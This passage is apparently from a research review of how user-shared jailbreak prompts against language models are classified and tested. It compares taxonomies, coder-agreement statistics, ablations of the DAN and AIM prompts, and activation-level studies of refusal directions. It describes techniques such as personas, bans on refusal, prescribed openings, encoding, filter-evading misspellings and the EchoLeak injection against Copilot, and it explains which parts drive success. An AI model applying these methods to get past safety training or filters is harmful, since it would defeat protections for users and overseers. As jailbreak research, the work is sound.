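- Competing objectives: the model recognises the request as one to refuse, but a stronger tendency to follow instructions or continue the text prevails. Weakening that tendency should restore refusal, even if the represented speaker stays the same.
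- Mismatched generalization: the prompt fails to activate the processes that normally lead to refusal. Those processes should be weakly active from the start, before the model has written anything that would make a refusal unlikely.

More than one of the three explanations could be true of the same prompt. Each could also be false, unlike an explanation that relies on a character defined only by its compliance. Some measurements already bear on the three. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an internal feature that is more active on persona jailbreaks than on other prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. A feature can be active during a jailbreak without causing it, so testing these claims would also require changing the feature and checking whether the model goes back to refusing.

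## How should a prompt that combines several techniques be labelled?

To test these claims on a whole collection, researchers must label what each prompt contains, and most user-shared prompts contain more than one technique. A coder (the person or program assigning labels) can record only the main technique, record all of them, put the prompt in a class for mixtures, or label each sentence separately. If the labels omit a technique, researchers can't use them to check whether it mattered.

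### One main technique per prompt

MLCommons chose a single label. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out the rules for version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark. They cover attacks that fit in one message and divide them into four families:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning, for instance through odd spellings or paraphrase.
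- Encoding abuse hides or transforms the request, for instance with a code, invisible characters or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers work through open instructions, such as a command to ignore earlier rules or a role to play.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together, as when a harmless context leads up to a harmful question.

The families split into narrower categories, the narrowest of which are called "leaves". Perturbation, for example, splits into edits made by hand for one prompt and edits designed for reuse. The handmade edits then split into changes to characters and changes to phrases.

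Every prompt must go in exactly one leaf, under these rules:

1. Each branching point has a single criterion, written as a sentence that names the deciding cue.
2. The cue must be observable in the prompt.
3. The coder goes by the dominant technique and ignores the topic and the possible harm.
4. If a prompt fits two leaves, the maintainers first tighten the definitions. If that fails, they split or merge categories, then place every prompt again.
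5. A prompt with no clearly dominant technique stays out of the taxonomy, at least until a later version.

A tie therefore leads to changing the scheme or excluding the prompt. This suits a benchmark because, as Maple and colleagues point out, counting one prompt in several categories would inflate coverage and make releases hard to compare. Benchmark builders can also write each test prompt to fit one leaf, but user-shared prompts already combine techniques, so the fifth rule could exclude many of them.

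Maple and colleagues call their categories mechanisms, but the categories are technique labels, because a coder assigns them from the text alone. They also don't correspond to the three explanations of why jailbreaks work. The description of in-scope attacks groups personas with commands to override earlier instructions, which persona selection and competing objectives would explain differently. It also groups Base64 with rigid formats and "prefix–suffix steering". If that steering includes prescribed openings, this group combines Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization, Base64, with their main example of competing objectives.

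Labelling a prompt by its "dominant" technique reintroduces a causal claim. Maple and colleagues assign each prompt to the primary means by which "unsafe intent passes model guardrails". A coder can see which technique takes up the most words or comes first, but not which one the prompt needed in order to work.

A single label also hides combinations. Suppose 100 prompts assign a persona, and 60 of them also prescribe the opening of the model's reply. Those with only a persona succeed 40% of the time, and those with both succeed 70% of the time. If coders always treat the persona as dominant, the collection shows 100 persona prompts with a 58% success rate and hides the higher success rate of the prompts that use both techniques.

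### Several labels per prompt

*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, gives each text every label that fits. Prompt injection means overriding the instructions of an AI application or its user, for example through text hidden in an email that an assistant reads. It overlaps with jailbreaking, and both use personas and instructions not to refuse.

The taxonomy has six classes, each defined by the part of the text that an attacker can change while keeping the request the same:

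| Class | Part of the text that changes |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself |
| Structural spoofing | its apparent source |
| Obfuscation | how legible it is |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply |
| Scenario framing | the situation or role |
| Output coercion | the form of the response |

Coders test for each class in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, because the other tests require readable words, and test for instruction manipulation last, because every injection contains an instruction.

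Coders label each span separately, where a span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one part. A persona and a ban on refusal in the same prompt therefore each get their own label. Coders use boundary rules to settle recurring disputes over which class applies. A persona given to the model counts as scenario framing, while a role the human claims counts as social engineering. Arguing that the model should not refuse is also social engineering, but forbidding refusal without an argument is output coercion.

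In 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, the median template had two classes and three narrower techniques, and only 38.3% had a single class. Of the 391 templates that used output coercion, only 3 used it alone. A coder limited to one label would have had to choose between output coercion and another class for the other 388.

*PIAtlas* also links each class to a property of the model. It attributes scenario framing to compliance's dependence on the trained assistant scenario, much as persona selection does. It attributes obfuscation partly to safety training that includes few encoded or reworded examples, as mismatched generalization does. But the tests for the labels check only the text, so a correct label is no evidence for the explanation linked to it.

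If a prompt can have several labels, the number of possible combinations grows quickly as labels are added. Six yes-or-no labels allow 63 combinations with at least one label, and most will contain too few prompts to compare. Coders can also assign labels too readily, as GPT-4 may have done for *WildTeaming at Scale*.

### A class for mixtures

Peláez-González and colleagues, who classify attacks by the failure in the model, define their three failures by where a request falls in relation to the training data:

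- Competing objectives: the request falls where helpful and harmful answers overlap, so training pulls both ways.
- Mismatched generalization: it falls in a region that pretraining covered and safety training did not.
- Weak robustness: it falls among harmful requests that safety training covered too thinly, so a small change to the wording can alter the response.

Mismatched generalization and weak robustness differ in whether safety training included no relevant examples or too few. A coder can't tell which from a prompt, and companies rarely publish their safety training data. In practice, Peláez-González and colleagues classify by technique. They assign ciphers and rare languages to mismatched generalization, and typos, paraphrases and meaningless suffixes to weak robustness.

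A fourth class, mixed attacks, holds methods that combine at least two of these failures. It contains ten published text-based methods, and a table records which failures each one combines. Three pair competing objectives with weak robustness, three pair mismatched generalization with weak robustness, two pair competing objectives with mismatched generalization, and two use all three. Keeping this table makes the mixed class informative. The word "mixed" alone would hide four different combinations. In general, k basic labels produce

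2ᵏ − k − 1

possible mixtures, which is 4 for three failures but 1,013 for Liu and colleagues' ten patterns. Yu and colleagues' hybrid category has the same drawback unless researchers also record what each hybrid contains.

A prompt can combine several techniques and still exploit only one failure. Peláez-González and colleagues treat personas, persuasion and demands to ignore ethics as "secondary objectives" that compete with safety, so a prompt that uses all three exploits a single failure in their scheme. Whether a prompt counts as a mixture of failures therefore depends on which failures the scheme assigns to its techniques.

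### A label for every sentence

In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) split the prompts in Liu and colleagues' collection into sentences and gave each sentence one of eight labels. Two of the researchers and an outside expert coded the prompts separately, then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-4 later labelled 841 sentences from 50 of these prompts, and about 80% of its labels matched the human ones.

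| Component | What the sentence does | GPT-4 correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene introduction | gives background | 61% | subject characteristic, 23% |
| Subject characteristic | describes the character | 88% | output constraint, 9% |
| Task operation | gives actions or rules | 71% | subject characteristic, 12% |
| Output specification | sets the expected content or format | 75% | dialogue example, 12% |
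| Output constraint | forbids certain content in the answer | 88% | subject characteristic, 5% |
| Dialogue example | shows a sample answer | 88% | output specification, 13% |
| Requirement reminder | repeats an earlier rule | 66% | output constraint, 13% |
| Question placeholder | marks where the request goes | 92% | task operation, 4% |

The most common confusion was between scenes and characters. Feng and colleagues found that most of these errors involved sentences that described a setting, such as a fictional world without morals, but also implied something about the character. GPT-4 also labelled some rules and reminders as character description. Automatic labels might therefore exaggerate how much of a prompt describes its character and make persona selection look more relevant than it is.

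Labelling each sentence preserves the order of a prompt's parts and how often they repeat, and it lets researchers remove one part at a time. However, a sentence can serve two purposes. One of Feng and colleagues' examples of a requirement reminder tells the model both to stay in character and never to refuse, but its label shows only that it is a reminder. Labelling spans, as *PIAtlas* does, would capture both instructions.

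Even this scheme includes a claim about causes. Feng and colleagues separate output constraints from output specifications because, they write, constraints exploit the model's training to follow instructions. This applies the idea of competing objectives to one type of sentence. But a coder can apply the label without accepting the explanation, because a ban on certain phrases is easy to recognise.

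Detail can also disappear when researchers combine labels from different levels. When Feng and colleagues broke down their sentence counts by Liu and colleagues' ten patterns, the counts included 80 question placeholders, close to one for each of Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts. Liu and colleagues had assigned an average of two patterns to each prompt, so Feng and colleagues probably listed most prompts under only one. That would make it hard to tell which sentences belong to character role play and which to assumed responsibility.

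### DAN under nine schemes

The table gives DAN's labels under each scheme. "Published" means the researchers applied the label to DAN or used DAN as an example. The other labels are inferences from each scheme's definitions and DAN's main features.

| Scheme | What gets a label | Label for DAN | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | failure in the model | competing objectives | published |
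| Peláez-González and colleagues | failure in the model | competing objectives | published |
| Marks and colleagues | character the model simulates | a new persona | published |
| Shen and colleagues | shared wording | "Basic" community | published |
| Liu and colleagues | techniques in the prompt | character role play, probably also assumed responsibility | inferred |
| Yu and colleagues | technique or hybrid | role-play, simulating another AI, or hybrid | inferred |
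| Maple and colleagues | dominant technique | overt carrier | inferred |
| Feng and colleagues | each sentence | subject characteristic, task operation, output specification, requirement reminder | inferred |
| *PIAtlas* | each span | scenario framing, output coercion, instruction manipulation | inferred |

Some of these labels are compatible because they describe different aspects of a prompt. DAN can belong to the "Basic" community, use character role play and exploit competing objectives at the same time. But the papers disagree about what the character does. Marks and colleagues attribute the answer to the character itself. Wei and colleagues attribute DAN's success to its instructions and fixed opening, and Peláez-González and colleagues attribute it to the demand that the model ignore ethics.

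Researchers also disagree about how to classify the fixed opening. Wei and colleagues attribute it to competing objectives, while Peláez-González and colleagues put forced affirmative openings under mismatched generalization, arguing that a model may be trained to refuse a request yet still complete a harmful answer that has already begun. In their main example, the attacker writes the opening directly into the model's output, which a DAN user can't do. But if the same reasoning applies when a prompt dictates the opening, DAN combines two failures and belongs in their mixed class, not under competing objectives. Feng and colleagues would probably call the opening an output specification, which they distinguish from the constraints that exploit instruction following.

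Maple and colleagues' scheme clearly places DAN, the best-known user-shared jailbreak prompt, in the family of overt carriers, but the category within that family is unclear. They distinguish direct overrides from role-play or template framing, and DAN includes both. If the coder can't decide which is dominant, DAN can't be classified below the family level.

### How far coders agree

Shen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, which measures agreement beyond chance among three or more coders. Their coders were judging whether a text is a jailbreak prompt, so the result doesn't show whether coders agree on the technique, let alone the cause.

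Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two coders each mark 97 of 100 prompts as persona-based, and 95 of these are the same prompts:

| | Coder B: persona | Coder B: not persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: persona | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| Coder A: not persona | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 95 + 1 = 96 prompts. If each coder had used the label just as often but at random, the expected agreement would be

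pₑ = 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418.

Cohen's kappa, the version for two coders, is therefore

κ = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31.

The coders agree 96% of the time mainly because both use the persona label for almost everything. Only five prompts received a "not persona" label from either coder, and only one of those received it from both. If each coder had marked 50 prompts as persona-based and they had again agreed on 96, kappa would have been 0.92.

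This example is close to real data, since Liu and colleagues put 97% of their prompts under pretending. Shen and colleagues instead had their coders label equal numbers of jailbreak and ordinary prompts. With an even split, a kappa of 0.925 corresponds to about 96% agreement between pairs of coders. With the same agreement on a sample containing the collection's natural share of jailbreak prompts, about 9%, kappa would have been about 0.77.

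Researchers have published some agreement figures for techniques, such as Yu and colleagues' kappa of 0.873. *PIAtlas* compares labels from a language model with those of its first author, who labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. It reports agreement as micro-F1:

F1 = 2 × matching labels / (labels from A + labels from B),

with the labels from all records pooled. If one coder assigns ten labels, the other assigns twelve, and nine match, F1 is 18/22, or 0.82. The model and the author scored 0.97 on classes and 0.92 on the narrower techniques. Micro-F1 does not correct for chance, so very common labels can raise it. The human coder had also helped design the scheme, and two outsiders might agree less.

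There appear to be no published agreement figures for mechanism labels. Peláez-González and colleagues report none for their three failures. Maple and colleagues require independent annotators to reach the same result, but their categories label techniques, so checking this would not measure agreement on mechanisms.

Coders could also agree closely on mechanisms without learning anything about models. If a manual tells them to assign every persona prompt to competing objectives, two coders who agree on which prompts use personas will also agree on the mechanism, whether or not the manual is right. A better test would compare the mechanism labels with the results of experiments that the coders had not seen.

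### Prompts that fit no label

Some prompts defeat a separate filter without changing the model's willingness to answer. For instance, misspelling a word might get a request past software that scans for forbidden terms. If the model would have answered the correctly spelled request, none of the three explanations applies. Maple and colleagues attribute perturbation partly to weaknesses in filters and partly to weaknesses in the model. Their tests assume no access to the system's internals, so the same response could result from either weakness.

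Testers who control the whole system can separate the filter's effect from the model's own refusal by sending the plain request with the filter switched off. If the model answers, only the filter was blocking the request. If it refuses, the jailbreak prompt must also have overcome the model's refusal.

*PIAtlas* includes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email addressed its instructions to the human recipient instead of the assistant, which helped it get past a classifier. The *PIAtlas* taxonomy labels this as instruction manipulation, which describes the text fairly but omits that it was written to deceive a filter. A separate field for the target would record this. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses both dimensions, sorting attacks in a grid of four targets by six techniques.

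Other jailbreaks have no technique in the text to label. A request may simply succeed on the fiftieth try. Peláez-González and colleagues include attacks that change only how the model picks its next word, and assign them to mismatched generalization. An attack may also be spread over several messages, so that no single message contains the whole technique. Maple and colleagues exclude these multi-message attacks, while *PIAtlas* labels each message separately. Coders need a "no technique found" category so that they don't invent a technique for these cases.

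### A coding protocol

The following protocol assigns several labels to a prompt and gives quotations for each. It separates causes from techniques, much as *SoK*, the survey behind JailbreakDB, distinguishes vulnerabilities from attacks.

1. Save the full prompt with the request replaced by a placeholder. Record the source and date, and link near-copies so that one popular text does not count as many independent examples.
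2. Choose a short list of techniques and write a test for each that a coder can apply to the text alone. Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy has 507 leaves, 106 of which come from threat modelling instead of published attacks. A list that long would leave most labels with too few user-shared prompts to compare.
3. Decode any hidden text, then apply every test in a fixed order. Mark the words that justify each label, and let one passage have several labels if it does several jobs.
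4. Use "other" for an unfamiliar technique and "none" when there is no technique. Add a new label only after the same technique turns up in unrelated sources.
5. Have two people label the same sample without discussing it. Include enough prompts with rare labels to measure agreement on them. Publish the table of agreements and disagreements for each label along with kappa, and calculate both before the coders settle their differences.
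6. If a study needs one label per prompt, derive it from the full set by a stated rule, such as the technique that takes up the most words. Keep the full set, and don't call the chosen technique the cause.
7. Test the prompt on a named model version, with and without the jailbreak text, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts. Note any filters.
8. List possible mechanisms for that model only. For each one, name the part of the prompt it depends on and a result that would count against it. Start every entry as "untested", and allow several entries or "unknown".
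9. When test results come in, update the mechanism entries and leave the technique labels alone. A persona that turns out to make no difference is still a persona.

For DAN, the technique labels would be an assigned persona, a claim that the usual rules do not apply, repeated reminders and a prescribed opening. The entries for possible mechanisms could look like this:

| Hypothesis | What it depends on | Result that would count against it | Status |
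|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | the character | the prompt works as well when it gives the same rules without a character | untested |
| Competing objectives | the instructions and prescribed opening | the prompt works as well with only the character | untested |
| Mismatched generalization | a kind of script missing from safety training | the model still complies after training to refuse harmful requests in similar scripts | untested |
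| Filter only | wording that a separate filter misses | the model refuses the plain request with the filter switched off | untested |

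## Can taking a prompt apart show which mechanism it depends on?

Ablation tests which parts of a prompt matter, which a coder reading the text can only guess. Researchers remove or change one part, send the altered prompt to the same model with the same requests, and compare the success rates. If the DAN prompt succeeded on 60% of requests with its character and 10% without it, that would show that the character matters on that model.

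Such a result identifies a part of the text, while the three explanations are about the model. Deleting DAN's character also removes the reason for many of its instructions, shortens the prompt and may bring it closer to the examples in safety training. A fall in success could therefore fit persona selection, competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Removing parts one at a time also doesn't show how they work together.

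### Two prompts with the same total effect

Suppose two jailbreak prompts each consist of a role and a format rule. The success rates below are invented.

| | Neither part | Role only | Format rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Second prompt | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Removing either part of the first prompt lowers its success by 0.50, so each part seems to account for nearly all of the effect. Removing either part of the second prompt lowers its success by only 0.02, so neither part seems to matter, although either one alone produces almost the full effect.

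The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, might look like a fair way to assign credit. It takes every order in which the parts could be added, records how much a given part raises the success rate when its turn comes, and averages the results. For k parts, with v(S) the success rate of the prompt containing only the parts in S, the value of part i is

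φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two parts there are only two orders. In the first prompt, the role adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second. In the second prompt it adds 0.56 or 0.02. Both averages are 0.29, and the format rule gets 0.29 as well. The Shapley value splits the total gain of 0.58 evenly in both cases and hides the difference between them.

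The interaction shows the difference:

I = v(both) − v(role) − v(format) + v(neither).

The interaction is 0.42 for the first prompt, whose parts need each other, and −0.54 for the second, whose parts can replace each other. Its size depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. In the first prompt, each part alone raises the log-odds of an answer by about 1.7. If those increases added up, the full prompt would succeed 38% of the time, whereas adding the increases in success rate gives 18%. Some of the apparent interaction between two parts can therefore come from the way log-odds convert to probabilities.

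The second prompt also exposes a weakness in the tests that the coding protocol proposes for DAN. The prompt works almost as well without its role, which would count against persona selection, and almost as well with only its role, which would count against competing objectives. Researchers who took both results at face value would reject both explanations, even if both were true. Each test can rule out only the claim that the prompt needs a particular part. Researchers have to test that part alone to find out whether it is enough by itself.

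### Three parts in one attack

Wei and colleagues' first combined attack uses a prescribed opening, rules against refusing, and encoding. They attribute the first two to competing objectives and the third to mismatched generalization, so taking the attack apart could show whether the two supposed failures work separately.

If the parts acted independently, the combined prompt would fail only on requests where all three parts fail. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as their separate success rates, the expected rate is

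1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

For GPT-4 this is 1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66, or about 0.61.

| Model | Opening | Rules | Encoding | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Each rate comes from only 32 requests, so we can't conclude that the parts interfered with each other on GPT-4 and helped each other on Claude. The 95% interval around the observed rate is about 39% to 72% for GPT-4 and 48% to 80% for Claude, and the expected rates are uncertain too. If we treat the measurements as separate samples, chance would produce a gap between the observed and expected rates as large as Claude's roughly one time in eight.

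The independence assumption is also doubtful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, in discussing repeated attempts, that the formula holds for a fixed chance of success on a given request and generally gives a different answer when applied to rates averaged over many requests. Some requests are easier than others for every technique. If the three parts had succeeded on the same easy requests, together they would have covered 0.34 of the set on GPT-4, the rate of the strongest part. With no overlap, they would have covered 0.81. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly notes that variants of one attack may succeed on different requests, so their combined coverage can exceed that of the best variant. GPT-4's 0.56 is well inside the range from 0.34 to 0.81, so it is compatible with the parts interfering with each other, working independently or helping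 each other.

For Claude, the same bounds support a firmer conclusion. The opening alone succeeded on no requests, the rules on 5 and the encoding on 12. Even with no overlap, the separate parts succeeded on at most 17 requests, but the combined prompt succeeded on 21. So at least four requests got a harmful answer only when the parts appeared together, whether or not the parts are independent. Four is a small number, and minor differences in wording could have changed a few borderline answers. When the researchers corrected a typo and reran the encoding tests on the GPT models, no count of harmful answers changed by more than one.

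We can't tell which parts produced the extra successes on Claude. Three parts make eight possible versions of a prompt, counting the plain request, and Wei and colleagues tested five: the plain request, each part alone, and all three together. Without results for the three pairs, we can't calculate a Shapley value or the effect of removing any one part. The prescribed opening never worked alone on Claude, but that doesn't rule out a role for competing objectives, because the opening may still have contributed to the combined attack.

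The parts interfered with each other most clearly on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The opening and the rules each succeeded on 28% of requests, but all 32 responses to the combined prompt were unclear. As with encoding alone, the model couldn't handle the encoded text. Encoding helped an attacker on GPT-4 and Claude but probably cancelled the effect of the other parts on GPT-3.5, so a part's contribution depends on both the prompt and the model, as a mechanism label does.

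### Removing parts of user-shared prompts

Yu and colleagues took apart AIM, the highest-scoring prompt in their collection. Like DAN, it combines an immoral character with instructions never to refuse. They changed one part at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation, the topic on which all five of their prompt categories had worked best.

Removing all the words that stressed the character's immorality cut the success rate by almost half, as did removing the statements about never refusing. Giving the model's character an ordinary name made little difference. Removing the demand for detailed answers mostly made the most harmful answers less detailed, and had less effect on how often the model answered.

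The two results give only tentative support, the first to persona selection and the second to competing objectives. The immorality test kept the character and removed only some of its traits, and those traits also specify which limits the model should ignore. Yu and colleagues did not test the same rules without a character.

They also didn't report a version with both sets of statements removed, so the two published results can't show whether the sets work together. Suppose removing either set halves the rate. Removing both might then cut it to zero, which would mean each set contributes its half separately, or leave it at half, which would mean neither helps without the other.

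Ablation also needs a prompt that works on the model being tested. AIM never succeeded on Claude v1.3 in Wei and colleagues' tests, so removing parts of it could not have lowered its success rate there. An unchanged rate would not have shown that those parts were irrelevant on every model.

Feng and colleagues built software that deletes, rephrases or replaces each component of a prompt and compares the results. In a case study on GPT-3.5, an expert chose a role-play prompt that worked well and found that deleting or replacing the character description reduced the prompt's success much more than changing any other component. Several other prompts gave similar results. The expert picked the prompts, and the study reports no average across the collection, so the results show that a role-play prompt can depend most on its character description, but not how often this happens.

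Character descriptions sometimes made up a large share of these prompts, so deleting one can remove much more text than deleting a reminder. Yu and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.21) between a prompt's length and its success rate, which is a reason to control for length even though it doesn't show that length causes success. Feng and colleagues also warn that deletion can remove necessary information or leave the prompt incoherent. A better control replaces the part with neutral text of similar length and function, much as Wei and colleagues did when they swapped a compliant opening for a neutral greeting.

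Rephrasing part of a prompt while keeping its meaning shows how much the success rate changes with wording alone. If rephrasing a character description lowers the success rate as much as deleting it, the model may be responding to the exact wording, and the deletion is poor evidence that the character mattered.

Removing a character also changes the style of the answers, which can change a judge's error rates. Researchers should therefore check the judge against human labels on answers from each version of the prompt.

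### Testing every combination

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts, drawing on themes from earlier jailbreaks. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing the task, rules and output instructions. They then made eight versions of each prompt by keeping or removing each part, without changing the wording or order of the parts that remained. They ran every version on four open models with 457 harmful requests from two test sets.

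The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. This control helps show whether removing part of the prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests again or stops it from giving useful answers to anything.

Averaged over models, test sets and prompts, the results without a persona resembled the first invented case, in that the scenario and the suffix each had a larger effect when the other was present. Adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Both additions produce the same prompt, so compliance must have been 15.3 points higher with the suffix alone than with the scenario alone. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised compliance by 12.4 points.

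This seems to make persona selection less important than the instructions, but the result may not apply to characters like DAN. The four prompts place the request in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical case analysis, and a professional in one of these settings is very different from DAN, whose main trait is ignoring rules. The scenario may also suggest who is speaking, so some of a character's effect could be counted under "scenario". The suffix combines several kinds of instruction, which would need separate tests to show the effect of each.

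A persona's effect also depends on the attack it is combined with. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave seven models five personas and tested each with three published attack methods. On Llama 2, a persona described as conscientious, which would not obviously encourage rule-breaking, raised the success rate by 0, 4 or 56 percentage points, depending on the attack. The average increase of 20 points is not close to any of the three results.

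*Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) applied pairs of automatic text transformations one after the other. Only 5% to 14% of ordered pairs, depending on the model, outperformed each transformation alone with both still present in the final text. Some of the other pairs failed before the text reached the model, because the second transformation overwrote the first. Pairs that succeeded on one model often failed on another. A coder who finds two techniques in a prompt therefore can't assume that they help each other, or even that both contribute.

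The number of answers needed to test every combination grows quickly. The four technique labels suggested for DAN would produce 16 versions of the prompt. To distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 385 requests per version if they treat the versions as separate samples. That is more than 6,000 answers for one prompt on one model. Using the same requests for every version can reduce this number by removing some of the variation between easy and hard requests.

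### From a part to a mechanism

Even testing every combination of a prompt's parts doesn't show how many failures the prompt exploits. In the first invented case, the success rates would be the same whether the role and the format rule overcome two separate obstacles to an answer or together overcome one that neither could overcome alone. In the second, the rates would be the same whether the parts trigger the same failure or two different ones, either of which is enough.

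Researchers can learn more by recording how the model replies as well as whether it complies. If a model adopts DAN's name and manner but still refuses, adopting the character's voice was not enough to make it comply. If it complies in the Assistant's usual voice, the new character may not have been necessary. Neither result is conclusive, because the Assistant could be playing DAN while keeping its own values, or could have become less scrupulous without changing its voice. But a defender of persona selection would have to say which of these happened and what else should follow from it.

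To test whether a prompt depends on competing objectives, it helps to compare how closely each model follows the prompt's rules when the request is harmless. If the prompt does depend on them, weakening the rules while keeping the character the same should reduce both obedience on harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. If compliance falls while obedience stays the same, something other than a weaker tendency to follow instructions must have caused the drop.

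Mismatched generalization is the hardest of the three to test by editing a prompt, because almost any edit changes how closely the text resembles the safety training data. Researchers can control this better by keeping the prompt the same and changing the training, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained models to assess a request before answering. Changing a signal inside a trained model as it processes the same prompt has a similar advantage, because the prompt's length, rules and familiarity stay fixed.

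## Do measurements inside models separate the families?

Different families of jailbreak prompts leave different traces inside a model, but most of the families researchers have compared also share a component. In open models, researchers can measure these traces and change them without changing the prompt, which avoids the main problem with ablation. It is hard to tell whether the shared component explains why the prompts work or only reflects that they worked.

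### Activations, directions and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A small open model typically has about 30 layers and computes 3,000 to 4,000 activations per token at each one.

Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is often the difference between two averages:

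v = average activation on group A − average activation on group B.

If A contains harmful requests and B contains harmless ones, a new prompt whose activations lie far along v resembles the harmful group. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a jailbreak prompt will succeed. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it from them while the model processes a prompt. Steering needs a control, because any large enough change can disrupt a model's answers.

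### The search for a shared direction

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls refusal in open models. As Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) summarise it in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, changing the activations along this direction was enough to make a model answer requests it normally refused. Because this was an intervention, it is good evidence that the direction affects refusal. It doesn't show how a jailbreak prompt changes the activations, or whether different prompts change them in the same way.

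Ball and colleagues studied this question in four models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), using 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues. For each effective type, they measured activations at the end of the user's message in a middle layer, with and without the jailbreak prompt. They averaged the differences across requests to get what they call a jailbreak vector.

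The individual differences clustered by type, so the families do differ measurably inside the models. In the Vicuna models, prompts with evil characters also lay close together, as did prompts that restrict the style of the answer. But the vectors for different types were partly aligned, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

To see how much such a similarity implies, suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part s and a part specific to its type, with all the parts perpendicular and all the vectors equally long. Then

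cosine similarity = |s|² / |v|².

A similarity of 0.5 means that the part the vectors share makes up half of each vector's squared length, or about 71% of its length. Subtracting any one vector removes the whole shared part, so a vector from one family can affect another family even though half of its squared length is specific to its own.

Ball and colleagues subtracted each vector from successful jailbreaks of every type. Whichever vector they used, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Adding the vectors to other harmful requests produced harmful answers far more often than adding a random vector did.

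The vectors transferred between types that Wei and colleagues assign to competing objectives and types they assign to mismatched generalization. This seems to count against separate mechanisms, but Ball and colleagues left out requests encoded in Base64, the leading example of mismatched generalization. They also measured activations at the end of the user's message, where Arditi and colleagues had found signs of the decision to refuse. Every effective jailbreak makes refusal less likely, so what the vectors share may partly represent the absence of refusal, which prompts would have in common even if they worked through different mechanisms.

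The same problem affects *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. The study used 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals from one category of harmful request to compute a direction. Removing that direction's influence substantially reduced jailbreaks in the other four categories. But a direction that contrasts jailbreaks with refusals is bound to capture whether the jailbreak succeeded, and transfer between categories of request doesn't show that different techniques work the same way.

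### Probes that fail on new families

Another 2024 study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which attempts succeeded on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model responded.

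When tested on the same methods they were trained on, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and more than 80% of the time on three. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy usually fell below 70% and was often worse than guessing, except on Mistral, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, though they add that universal features may exist that their probes cannot detect.

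The probes may have failed to transfer simply because they learned to recognise the methods in their training prompts. Suppose half of those prompts use a method that succeeds 90% of the time and half use one that succeeds 10% of the time. A probe that only recognises the method would be right on 90% of these prompts but couldn't predict whether a third method would succeed. On Qwen2.5, the best method succeeded on more than 60% of requests, while the median method succeeded on 10%. The overall data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but unless each method did too, a probe could score well by recognising the method. It would then fail on a new method even if all methods worked through the same mechanism.

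Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Pushing activations towards what a probe associated with jailbreak success increased harmful answers, and pushing them the other way reduced them. Nonlinear probes worked better for this than linear ones. The features the probes detect therefore affect whether a model complies. However, the researchers tested steering on 100 plainly worded requests, so the results don't show that each family of jailbreak prompts works by changing those features.

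The two studies are compatible. Ball and colleagues show that families share a component that can change the outcome, while Kirch and colleagues show that what predicts success in some families often doesn't predict it in another family. Both would be true if prompts first affect a model in different ways and then weaken refusal in a similar way.

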